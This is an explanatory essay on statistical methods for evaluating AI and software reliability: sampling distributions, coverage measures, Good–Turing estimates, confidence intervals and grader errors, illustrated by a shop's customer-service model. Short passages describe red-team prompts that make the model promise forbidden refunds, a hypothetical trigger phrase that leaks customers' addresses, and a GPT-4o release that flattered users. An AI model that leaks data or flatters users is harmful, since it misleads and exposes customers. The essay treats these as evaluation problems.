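One example is hidden state, which is information a program keeps from one run to the next. A program might add one to a counter each time it runs, then fail when the counter wraps around to zero after 65,535 successful runs. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that an engineer must first define a trial, including its starting state. Runs that inherit a counter from earlier runs are not independent, so the coin-toss model does not apply to them. The remedy in the 1997 guidelines is to count the state as part of the input.

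That remedy works for language models too. The model's parameters stay fixed while customers use it, so new conversations start from the same state unless the shop's software carries something over. But within a conversation, each answer depends on what came before, and the model may handle a question well in the first message and badly in the twentieth. The shop should therefore sample whole conversations. If it uses an agent that keeps notes about customers, it should restore the same notes before each trial or treat them as part of the input.

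Daniels and Tudor's next example is a program that cannot handle 29 February. If it starts running on 1 March 2016, it works for 35,040 hours and then fails on 29 February 2020. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, call this a textbook sampling mistake, because the test should have included a proper sample of the dates on which people would use the program. Ladkin similarly treats the date as an input and sees no basis for confidence in how the program will handle a date it has never processed.

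Their mathematics is sound, but testers have to know that the date matters. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that a program didn't depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working as intended. This problem is worse for learned systems, since nobody can list all the features of a message that might affect the answer. A random sample of real messages helps, because it includes those features in their usual proportions even if nobody has thought of them. But it cannot include messages that haven't been sent yet, such as those about unwanted presents in the shop's first January.

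Daniels and Tudor's third example is Ariane 5, a European rocket that reused software from Ariane 4 and was lost on its first flight in 1996. They take this as a warning that even a small change in the operational profile can be catastrophic. The warning is good, but the example supports the definition, because the software's failure rate on Ariane 4 flights did not apply to Ariane 5 flights. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that past and future distributions must be identical, "not merely similar".

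How strictly the shop needs to follow this rule depends on the failure rate it wants to establish. If 0.1% of the probability moves to new inputs, the failure rate can change by at most 0.1 percentage points, even if the system fails on every new input. An increase that large would invalidate a claim that a safety system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, but it would only raise the shop's failure rate from 6% to 6.1%. For a customer-service model, a similar distribution is good enough if the shop knows roughly how similar it is.

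Ladkin and Littlewood also require testers to detect every failure and raise no false alarms, which is a harder condition for AI evaluations to meet. If the shop's grader misses a tenth of the bad answers and wrongly rejects 2% of the good ones, the measured failure rate will be about 7.3% when the true rate is 6%.

Daniels and Tudor concede that the coin-toss model may suit some software, such as a simple safety interlock without state. Littlewood and Strigini give a more substantial example, the main software protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor. It was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, and statistical testing eventually showed with high confidence that it met this target. Littlewood and Strigini also note that Daniels and Tudor make a statistical argument themselves when they cite almost 30 years of good experience with aviation software.

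### Choosing the distribution

The choice of distribution can decide which of two models looks better. Suppose the shop is comparing models A and B, and divides its questions into routine ones and disputes:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on routine questions | 2% | 5% |
| Failure rate on disputes | 30% | 10% |
| Failure rate in ordinary traffic (5% disputes) | 3.4% | 5.25% |
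| Failure rate on a test set with 50% disputes | 16% | 7.5% |

Model A is better on an ordinary week's questions, and model B is better on a test set that an employee filled with interesting cases. Both results are correct. B is better than A once disputes make up more than about 13% of the questions, so if they rise to 20% after Christmas, B will be better for real customers too.

Public benchmarks involve the same choice. *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (2024), which discusses such rank reversals, notes that evaluators commonly report a plain average over a benchmark's items. One of its examples is a benchmark that tests whether models follow formatting instructions, with 494 items covering 248 types of format. A plain average gives each item a weight of 1/494, so formats that happen to have more items count for more. There is little reason to expect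 these weights to match anyone's actual use.

Weighting questions by frequency of use is the natural choice if the shop wants to predict how many customers will get a bad answer, but it treats all bad answers as equally harmful. If a failure on a routine question costs the shop €2 and a failure in a dispute costs €50, model A's failures cost about 79 cents per question in ordinary traffic and model B's about 35 cents. Model B is then the better choice, even though it fails more often. Agreeing on the costs is the hard part, particularly when customers bear some of them.

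Rare but serious cases also need more tests than their frequency would give them. Musa adjusts the number of tests for critical operations. Linger suggests a separate distribution for functions that rarely run but must work when they do, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. The shop could test 250 routine questions and 250 disputes, then weight the two failure rates by 95% and 5% to estimate the rate for all its traffic. If it averaged the 500 results without weighting them, it would report a 16% failure rate for model A, almost five times the rate customers would experience.

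An overall rate can be misleading for some groups of customers even when the weights are right. If 90% of customers write in the shop's main language and get bad answers 4% of the time, and the other 10% get bad answers 24% of the time, the overall rate is 6%. The shop should report the groups separately, because a customer in the smaller group would reasonably want to know about the 24%. This takes a larger sample, since each group needs enough questions of its own.

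### Searching for failures

None of these distributions describes people who are trying to make the model fail. NIST's ARIA programme tests for them separately. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* lists the programme's three parts: model testing, which checks whether a system performs as advertised; red-teaming, in which people probe it for malicious uses; and field testing with people in realistic situations.

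If the shop hires a red team that tries 200 prompts, and 12 of them get the model to promise a forbidden refund, the team has succeeded 6% of the time. This happens to equal the failure rate on customers' questions, but it depends on how the team chose its prompts. A cleverer team might have succeeded with 50 prompts and a lazier one with two. Frankl and colleagues call this a detection rate, and point out that it need not be related to the failure rate in use. The 12 prompts prove that the failures exist, but the failures might affect one customer in a hundred or one in ten million. The shop would have to sample its real traffic to find out.

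A search can still be the better way to improve a system. Frankl and colleagues consider a program with one group of failing inputs, which testers remove as soon as they hit it. If the group accounts for one use in 1,000, then 500 random tests from the operational profile have a 0.999^500, or 61%, chance of missing it. Testers whose hunches lead them to it once in every 100 tries have a 0.99^500, or 0.7%, chance of missing it. If their hunches are worse than chance, random testing is more likely to find the group. When a program has several groups of failures, a search may find many trivial ones and miss the one that customers often encounter. This analysis assumes that a fix removes the whole group and breaks nothing else. That is optimistic for code and more so for a model, because new training can change its answers to unrelated questions.

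Sampling ordinary traffic understates what a determined attacker can do. For example, a strange phrase might make the model reveal a customer's address half the time but appear in only one in a billion ordinary messages. The phrase would add almost nothing to the failure rate, and no practical sample of traffic would include it. An attacker who knows the phrase can use it every time, and has a 97% chance of success within five attempts. If the attacker posts it online, the distribution of ordinary traffic changes too.

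Attackers who don't know such a phrase can keep trying, since they need only one success. Even if each attempt has a 0.1% chance of working, 3,000 independent attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success, and a simple program could send them in an afternoon. Real attackers also learn from the model's replies. The shop should therefore judge its security by what skilled testers achieve with a stated amount of time and access. Even if these testers find nothing, a more persistent attacker may still succeed.

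## What it means for a sample to cover a distribution

Testers use "coverage" for at least three quantities: the share of a system's internal parts that the tests exercise, the share of a list of categories that the tests include, and the share of the input distribution's probability that belongs to kinds of input already seen. A test set can reach 100% on one of these and score low on the others.

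### Lines of code and neurons

Structural coverage of ordinary code shows which lines no test has run, though a line that has run may still be wrong. In a neural network every input runs nearly the same code, so *DeepXplore* (2017), which describes a tool for testing such networks, proposed counting neurons instead. A neuron is a small computing unit that outputs a number for each input. The tester chooses a threshold, and a neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds the threshold on at least one test:

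neuron coverage = covered neurons / all neurons

Neuron coverage depends heavily on the activation threshold. In a six-neuron example in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020), coverage is 67% at a threshold of 0 and 17% at 0.75. At 0.75, a standard set of 10,000 handwritten-digit images covered between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in the three networks that *DeepXplore* tested. Neuron coverage can therefore at least be used to distinguish a thin test set from a varied one.

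But tests with higher neuron coverage don't seem to find more failures. Harel-Canada and colleagues took two methods for making adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly so that a network gets them wrong) and changed both to activate more neurons as well. They generated 2,095 test suites for eight networks that classified images or steered a car. Only 2 of their 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between neuron coverage and finding failures, while 33 showed a negative one. The images also tended to look less natural as coverage rose.

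Coverage criteria divide a neural network's possible internal states into small cells. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that adversarial examples occur throughout these cells, so a passed test in one cell is weak evidence about the other inputs in it. The paper attributes earlier successes of high-coverage testing to the deliberate search for adversarial examples that came with it.

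Later criteria measure how the outputs of neurons vary together. *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) argues that a leading one, NLC, lacks properties that any coverage measure needs. Adding a test should never lower coverage, but NLC is based on variance, which can fall. If two tests make a neuron output 10 and −10, the variance is 100, and adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. NLC's designers proposed ignoring tests that don't raise the figure, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. In the paper's experiments, changing only the order lowered NLC by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a team cannot tell how close its tests are to full coverage.

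Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tried seven coverage criteria on language models with up to 7 billion parameters. Coverage usually rose when the test texts were more varied (in 26 of 33 setups) or more evenly spread across categories (in 30 of 33). But altered inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than altered inputs that didn't, and using coverage to guide the search for adversarial examples increased the number found by less than 5%. These models are small and old by current standards, but measuring coverage on larger ones would take more computation, and nothing in the results suggests it would be more useful. For the shop, neuron coverage would mostly show whether its test questions were all alike, which an employee could see by reading them.

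### Lists of categories and their combinations

The shop can list the kinds of question it cares about and check that its test set includes each one. The list might contain topics, languages, customer groups, or the rules in the refund policy. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) proposes a similar check for software that developers specify in natural-language prompts. The check measures which of a prompt's requirements have matching tests. The shop could do the same with the instructions it gives its model.

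Results by category also show weaknesses that an average hides. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of a mathematics benchmark where the overall score was 54% but scores by topic ranged from 27% to 74%.

Bohacek and colleagues also found a way to generate the categories automatically. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into many thousands of separate features, which researchers can label as concepts. Using one for a small Llama model, they identified 314 concepts that were missing from a suite of ten benchmarks, including legal concepts and concepts about the AI's own instructions. The method can only find gaps that correspond to the autoencoder's concepts, and people who write lists by hand similarly miss topics they haven't thought of.

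Some failures appear only when several factors come together. The model might handle disputes well in English and delivery questions well in Polish, but handle disputes in Polish badly. Suppose the shop lists four factors:

| Factor | Number of values |
|---|---|
| Topic | 5 |
| Language | 4 |
| Time since delivery | 3 |
| Customer's tone | 2 |

There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 120 full combinations. Combinatorial coverage, a measure that researchers at NIST have developed, counts combinations of only two or three factors at a time, on the assumption that most failures depend on only a few. The number of pairs of values is:

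(5 × 4) + (5 × 3) + (5 × 2) + (4 × 3) + (4 × 2) + (3 × 2) = 71

One conversation includes six of these pairs, so a few conversations can cover many of them. Covering all of them takes at least 20 conversations, because there are 20 pairs of topic and language and each conversation has only one. With carefully chosen values for the other two factors, 20 are enough. There are 154 combinations of three values, and 60 conversations can cover them all. Covering pairs or triples instead of full combinations avoids more conversations as the number of factors grows. Ten factors with four values each have more than a million full combinations but only 720 pairs.

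If none of the 20 conversations pairs Polish with a dispute, the shop knows it hasn't tested that pair. It needs several conversations for each pair that matters, because the model could answer one dispute in Polish well and the next one badly. The shop also can't estimate the failure rate for customers from these conversations, since they include rare pairs as readily as common ones.

### The probability of kinds already seen

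Sample coverage is the share of the input distribution's probability that belongs to kinds of input already in the sample, so common kinds count for more than rare ones. Suppose the shop draws 2,000 conversations at random from its traffic, and an employee assigns each one a topic. Some topics appear hundreds of times, and 140 appear exactly once. The shop wants to know what share of future conversations will be about topics that aren't in the sample.

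It may seem impossible to answer this from the sample alone, but Alan Turing worked out a method while breaking Enigma codes during the Second World War, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. To see how the Good–Turing estimate works, take one conversation out of the sample and check whether its topic appears among the other 1,999. Then put it back and do the same with the next one. The topic will be missing from the rest exactly 140 times out of 2,000, or 7% of the time. A future conversation comes from the same distribution, so it has about a 7% chance of being about a new topic. If f1 is the number of kinds seen exactly once and n is the sample size, then:

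estimated sample coverage = 1 − f1/n = 1 − 140/2,000 = 93%

The algebra follows the same reasoning. Let p be the probability of a particular topic. It appears exactly once in n conversations with probability n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1), because any of the n conversations could be the one that contains it. Adding this up over all topics gives the expected value of f1, and dividing by n gives:

expected f1/n = Σ p × (1 − p)^(n−1), summed over all topics

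A topic is missing from n − 1 conversations with probability (1 − p)^(n−1), and when missing, it adds p to the unseen probability. The sum is therefore the expected unseen probability after n − 1 conversations, which is why Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, describe the estimate as unbiased for a sample with one observation removed. For the shop, the average error from using all 2,000 conversations is at most 0.05 percentage points.

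Chance adds a larger error. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the mean squared error is at most about 0.62/n, even for the least favourable distribution. With 2,000 conversations, the typical error is therefore no more than about 1.8 percentage points. A guarantee for a single sample is weaker. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a result by McAllester and Ortiz that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate is within this margin:

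1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/n)

For 95% confidence (γ = 0.05), the margin is about 11 percentage points. Sample coverage is probably close to 93%, but this guarantee rules out only values below about 82%.

The shop's overall failure rate already allows for the 7% of conversations expected to be on new topics. Suppose the model fails in 80 of the 2,000 conversations, or 4%, and 21 of those failures are on the 140 topics that appear only once. That is a 15% failure rate on one-off topics, which by the same reasoning as before is also an estimate of the failure rate on unseen topics.

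That changes if the shop uses the 80 failures to improve the model's instructions. Even if the new instructions eliminate every failure on the topics in the sample, the model may still fail on 15% of the 7% of conversations about other topics, which is about 1% of all conversations, while a new run on the same 2,000 conversations would show no failures.

### Software testing as a search for species

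Ecologists have a similar problem when they trap insects in a rainforest and want to know how much of the population belongs to species they haven't caught. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their methods to fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and checks for crashes. Each input corresponds to an insect, and its species can be the path it takes through the code.

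In one example, a fuzzer tested libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had appeared exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was 447 divided by 63.6 million, or about 7 in a million. After 24 hours the estimate was less than 1 in a million. The fuzzer found no crashes in a week.

Böhme argues that this estimate also gives an upper limit on the chance of an undiscovered failure. We can split each path into two species, one for the inputs that crash the program and one for the inputs that don't. If no input has caused a crash so far, all the crashing species are still undiscovered, even those on paths that the fuzzer has already taken. The split doesn't change the number of species seen once, because every input so far belongs to a non-crashing species. So f1/n still estimates the total probability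 of all undiscovered species, which include the crashing ones. After 12 hours, the estimated chance that the next input would crash libjpeg-turbo was therefore at most about 7 in a million.

This "upper bound" is an estimate and can be too low. If Böhme had treated all paths as one species, that species would no longer be a singleton after two inputs, and the estimated risk would be zero, which two successful runs don't establish. A reliable limit has to stay above zero even when no species has appeared exactly once.

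The argument also applies only to inputs that the fuzzer can generate and failures that its tools can detect. The same input must always belong to the same species, so for a program that makes random choices, Böhme suggests treating those choices as part of the input. The shop would have to do this for a model whose answers vary. The probability of each species must also stay roughly stable, but many fuzzers change these probabilities by building new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code. Böhme still found the estimates reasonably accurate in trials on six programs, and *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) presents estimators that allow for the changing probabilities. The shop would also change the probabilities if an employee chose each new test question after seeing which earlier ones had failed.

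Inputs that belong to several species need a different count. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, treat each part of the code as a species, so one run can discover many. In their example, the 100th run enters a rarely used branch, and the number of parts seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing 1,021 by the 100 runs gives 10.21, which cannot be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one such part, which gives 3 out of 100. On real programs, this method's median error was a fifth of the usual estimate's. Likewise, if one conversation raises five topics that appear nowhere else, the shop should count that conversation once.

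Some computer scientists reject this kind of extrapolation altogether. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, quotes Rushby's 1992 argument that engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because its behaviour is continuous, whereas software can behave completely differently on neighbouring inputs. Böhme replies that modern estimators don't depend on continuity. This is a good reply, because f1/n is an estimate of how often new behaviour will appear, not of what it will be. A sceptic can still write a program with a branch that almost no input reaches. Böhme says that typical programs don't look like this, but even in a program that does, the branch adds almost nothing to the failure rate. It matters only if a failure there would do great harm or if an attacker is looking for it.

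### How high sample coverage can mislead

Sample coverage depends on how the shop divides its traffic into kinds. When the kinds are topics, coverage is 93%. If every distinct wording counted as its own kind, nearly every one of the 2,000 conversations would be the only one of its kind, and coverage would be close to zero. If the only kinds were "refunds" and "everything else", coverage would be 100%.

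Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, measure how much of the probability belongs to kinds of input with fewer than a chosen number of examples. They used 1,533 recordings from motion sensors worn by people doing everyday activities. They divided the recordings first into 14 activities, then into 44 kinds by adding the tilt of the sensor, and then into 78 by adding the intensity of the movement. The share of the probability in kinds with too few examples grew, although the recordings stayed the same.

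In another set of recordings, divided still more finely, about 95% of the probability was in kinds with fewer than five examples. Pal and colleagues got the same figure for 275 hospital admissions grouped by diagnosis. They take the match as evidence of a general property of machine learning in use. That seems doubtful, because they chose how finely to divide the data, and a finer division would push either figure towards 100%.

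Dividing questions into kinds is useful if good answers to some questions of a kind are evidence about the rest. The shop can partly check this. If the model's failures on a topic are nearly all in Polish, the shop should divide that topic by language. It should also choose the categories before calculating coverage, since merging topics can raise the figure.

Even with sensible categories, high coverage can leave out a rare but very important kind of conversation. If one conversation in 10,000 comes from a customer injured by a product, leaving out this kind lowers sample coverage by only 0.01 percentage points, and a random sample of 2,000 has an 82% chance of containing none. A shop that handles a million conversations a year would still hear from about 100 injured customers. Pal and colleagues suggest multiplying each kind's probability by a weight for how serious a mistake would be,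 but somebody has to think of injured customers before giving them a weight. Once the shop has thought of them, it should write tests for them whatever the coverage.

The grader also has to check for the right failure. A fuzzer can trigger an attack that gives an ordinary user an administrator's powers, but Böhme points out that it won't detect the attack without a check for that kind. Similarly, if the shop's grader checks only refund amounts and deadlines, a conversation in which the model reveals another customer's address will count as a success. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, and none of its pre-release evaluations specifically tracked flattery. Testing more conversations of the same kinds would have raised coverage without exposing the problem.

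### Sampling each group separately

A simple random sample gives every conversation the same chance of selection, so small groups get few tests. Suppose 90% of the shop's customers write in English, 9% in German and 1% in Polish. A simple random sample of 500 conversations would contain about five in Polish, too few to judge reliably how well the model handles the language.

In a stratified sample, the shop divides its traffic into groups and draws a random sample from each, choosing the sizes itself:

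| Language | Share of traffic | Conversations tested | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 300 | 12 | 4% |
| German | 9% | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Polish | 1% | 100 | 30 | 30% |

As with the test set of routine questions and disputes, the shop has to weight each group's failure rate by the group's share of traffic:

overall failure rate = Σ (share of traffic × failures / conversations tested), summed over all groups

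This gives (0.90 × 4%) + (0.09 × 10%) + (0.01 × 30%) = 4.8%, instead of the unweighted 10.4%. The weighted figure is slightly less precise than one from a simple random sample, with a typical error of about 1.05 percentage points compared with 0.96, because fewer of the tests are in English. But the shop has 100 Polish conversations to learn from, and it would want to know about a failure rate of 30%.

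Pal and colleagues use a version of this formula with two groups, one for kinds with enough data and one for the rest. The formula can also be used to calculate how much an untested group could matter. If the shop tests only the topics that make up 93% of its traffic and the model gets 96% of those conversations right, the model's overall accuracy could be anywhere from 89.3%, if it fails on all the other topics, to 96.3%, if it makes no mistakes on them.

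The groups must include all the traffic, so the shop needs a group for "other languages", and each group's share must be right. If Polish customers grow to 10% of the total and English ones fall to 81%, the same three failure rates give an overall rate of 7.1%. The shop can recalculate this without running new tests, provided the model still fails as often as before within each language.

Stratifying also changes the Good–Turing calculation. A topic that appears once among the 100 Polish conversations represents much less traffic than one that appears once among the 300 English ones. The shop should therefore calculate f1/n separately for each language, counting the same topic in two languages as two kinds, and then weight each result by that language's share of traffic.

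## How precisely a sample measures a failure rate

If the shop drew another 500 questions from the same traffic and ran the same model on them, it would probably get a slightly different score. The shop can estimate from a single sample how much such scores usually vary.

### The standard error of a score

Suppose the shop is considering a cheaper model, and the grader accepts 450 of its 500 answers, or 90%. Count each right answer as 1 and each wrong answer as 0, and let p be the probability that the model gets a random question right. The average is then p. A right answer is 1 − p above the average, and a wrong one is p below it. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the average, is:

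p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p × (1 − p)

The variances of independent answers add up, so the total for n answers has a variance of n × p × (1 − p). Dividing the total by n to get a success rate divides the variance by n². The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's rate and the true rate:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500) = 1.34 percentage points

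About 95% of samples give a rate within 1.96 standard errors of the true one, so the shop can report 90% plus or minus 2.6 points. The range from 87.4% to 92.6% is called a 95% confidence interval because intervals calculated this way contain the true rate for about 95% of samples. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

The failure rate has the same margin of error. At 10% plus or minus 2.6 points, the shop could get about a quarter more or fewer bad answers than it expects.

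*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommended reporting the standard error with every evaluation score, which few developers did at the time. Much of the later work on the subject builds on it.

The formula works badly on small samples. If a model gets 20 out of 20 questions right, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which runs from 84% to 100% in this case. In their simulations with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. That shortfall is mild, but the zero-width interval is a worse problem because the shop would get it just when the model looked ready for release. For 450 out of 500, the Wilson interval is 87.1% to 92.3%, which is so close to the usual interval that the choice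 of formula hardly matters.

### Detecting a drop between two versions

Suppose a new version of the model has a true success rate of 87%, down from 90%. If the shop tests each version on its own 500 questions, the two variances add up, and the standard error of the difference is:

√((0.9 × 0.1 + 0.87 × 0.13) / 500) = 2.0 points

To keep false alarms to 5%, the shop would treat a difference as real only if it exceeded 1.96 standard errors, or just under 4 points. A true drop of 3 points would produce a difference that large only 32% of the time. This probability is the test's power. For 80% power, the true drop has to be 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors, because an estimate has an 80% chance of landing above a point 0.84 standard errors below its true value. Solving for the number of questions gives:

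n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.87 × 0.13) / 0.03² ≈ 1,770

The shop would need 1,770 separate questions for each version, or 3,540 in total. With fewer, it could easily miss the drop. This is why non-inferiority rules require evidence that a new version is not much worse.

Asking both versions the same questions is cheaper. Suppose the results on 500 shared questions are:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
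|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 420 | 30 |
| **Old version wrong** | 15 | 35 |

The versions score 90% and 87%, and they differ on only 45 questions. Let b be the share that only the old version gets right (6%) and c the share that only the new one gets right (3%). The difference on a single question is 1, −1 or 0, so its average is b − c and its average square is b + c. This gives:

standard error of the paired difference = √((b + c − (b − c)²) / n) = 1.33 points

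The drop is now 3 points plus or minus 2.6, which excludes zero. With this much disagreement, 80% power takes about 780 questions, which both versions answer. Miller gives a general version of the formula:

paired variance = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation

SE_A and SE_B are the two versions' standard errors. The correlation is high when both versions tend to fail the same questions, as is likely for two versions of one model.

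The 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single comparison. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and compared every pair. In 19% of the simulations, at least one of the six comparisons showed a false difference. Among six real models on 1,497 shared questions, 5 of the 15 pairs seemed to differ, but only 3 still did after a correction for the number of comparisons. If the shop tries several wordings of its instructions and keeps the best-scoring one, it should retest that one on new questions.

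Even large benchmarks can fail to separate models with similar scores. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed the scores of nine older models on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, and found that 3 of the 8 differences between adjacently ranked models were not statistically significant. Only the overall scores were public, so Chandrahas could not use a paired test, which might have detected those differences.

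### Repeating questions and asking new ones

Each result depends on which question the shop drew and on the model's random choices in answering it. The total variance is the sum of the two parts:

total variance = variance of the success rate between questions + average variance between answers to the same question

Suppose the cheaper model always gets 80% of the questions right and gets each of the other 20% right half the time. Its overall success rate is 90%. The variance between questions is 0.04 and the variance between answers is 0.05, which add up to the 0.09 used above. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces only the second part:

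| Different questions | Answers to each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1.34 points |
| 500 | 5 | 1.00 points |
| 500 | Unlimited | 0.89 points |
| 2,500 | 1 | 0.60 points |

If asking a new question costs no more than repeating an old one, the shop should ask new ones. It also shouldn't treat five answers to each of 500 questions as 2,500 independent results, because that would understate the standard error as 0.60 points instead of 1.00.

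Some evaluators run the same questions several times and report only how much the total score varies between runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that this omits the variation that comes from the choice of questions.

Repeats are more useful when comparing two models, because pairing already removes much of the variation between questions. Wang calculates how much typical pairs of models must differ on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for the difference to be significant. The gap must be about 11 points with separate samples, 8 with pairing, and between 2 and 4 with both pairing and averaging over repeated answers. Averaging helps this much because, on most of the evaluations Wang studied, random output added more to the paired variance than the choice of questions did.

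Lowering the temperature, which controls how often a model picks a less likely token, is a worse way to reduce the variation. At zero, the model should always pick the most likely token. In one of Miller's examples, a model's chance of getting a true-or-false question right is equally likely to be anywhere from 33% to 100%, so it is right 67% of the time on average. At temperature zero, it always gives the answer it favours, which is right whenever that chance is above 50%, as it is for 75% of the questions. The evaluation would then report 75% for a model that gives customers the right answer 67% of the time. The shop should evaluate the model at the temperature its customers will get.

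### Different answers at temperature zero

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, explains why a model's answers can vary even at temperature zero.

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of a sum can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, because the 0.1 is lost when the computer adds it to such a large number, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. A server that runs a language model processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. To save time, the software divides up its sums differently for different batch sizes, which slightly changes the score of each possible next token. If two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

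A customer's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. Thinking Machines Lab found that the calculations in running a language model usually don't depend on the order in which processor cores finish their work, although engineers had often blamed that unpredictable order for varying answers.

The lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as the physicist's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". After the lab changed the software to do its sums the same way for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The change slowed the model, and in a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible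 RL Training* (2025) describes how developers built this method into SGLang, a program for serving language models.

With such software, the shop could replay a failure exactly, as it can with the refund calculator. Its estimate of the failure rate would still be uncertain, because it would be testing only 500 of all the questions customers might ask.

Differences between runs matter more for agents, because an early mistake can affect every later step. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. One benchmark simulates an airline's customer service, including refunds. If p is the share of runs in which a model completes a task, its consistency on that task is:

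consistency = (2p − 1)²

The consistency score is 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Average consistency was low for all the models, even though using only five runs makes models look more consistent than they are. A task that a model completes half the time would score 0.2 on average instead of 0, because five runs sometimes split four to one or all come out the same by chance. Newer models were not reliably more consistent, and smaller ones often did as well as larger ones or better. But the airline benchmark had only 26 usable tasks, too few to measure small differences between models.

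### Questions that share a source

The standard error formula assumes that the questions are independent. Suppose the shop instead takes its 500 questions from 50 long conversations, ten from each. If the model misunderstands what a customer bought, it may get all ten wrong. When each source provides m questions, and the results on two questions from the same source have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of:

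1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With a correlation of 0.3, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The standard error rises from 1.34 to 2.6 points, so the 500 questions give only as much precision as about 135 independent ones.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate this effect by checking whether scores on questions from the same source tend to be above or below average together. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the ordinary standard error was 0.44 points and the clustered one was 1.34, just over three times as large. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in several languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

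*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measures the effect of clustering by drawing many samples of 100 mathematics problems. When each problem came from a different template, the score typically varied by 2.7 points. With ten variants of each of ten templates, it varied by 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time. Clustering mattered less for programming tasks, where scores on 40 tasks varied by 7.1 points if the tasks came from anywhere in the benchmark and by 9.0 if they came from only two software projects.

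Clustered formulas are less reliable when there are few sources. In Qiu's experiment with ten templates, the intervals from a clustered method still contained the true score only 85% of the time, because ten templates are too few to estimate well how much templates differ. Qiu suggests estimating the correlation from earlier evaluations instead. The shop can avoid most of the problem by taking one question from each of 500 conversations. If it grades every answer in a conversation, it should treat that conversation as a cluster.

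### Errors by the grader

A larger sample reduces chance variation but doesn't correct a grader's mistakes. These matter most when failures are rare. Suppose the model gives a bad answer 0.1% of the time, and the grader catches 99% of bad answers but wrongly flags 0.5% of good ones. In 100,000 answers, the grader would produce:

| | Number | Flagged by the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers | 100 | 99 |
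| Good answers | 99,900 | about 500 |

The reported failure rate is about 0.6%, six times the true rate of 0.1%, and five out of six flagged answers are good. Because the sample is so large, the 95% interval is narrow, roughly 0.55% to 0.65%, but the true rate is far below it. Even a perfect model would appear to fail 0.5% of the time.

If the shop knows how often the grader makes each kind of mistake, it can work backwards. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) starts from an equation like this one:

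reported rate = detection rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this is (0.5985% − 0.5%) / (99% − 0.5%) = 0.1%. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using it for language-model graders and estimating the two rates from answers that people have also labelled.

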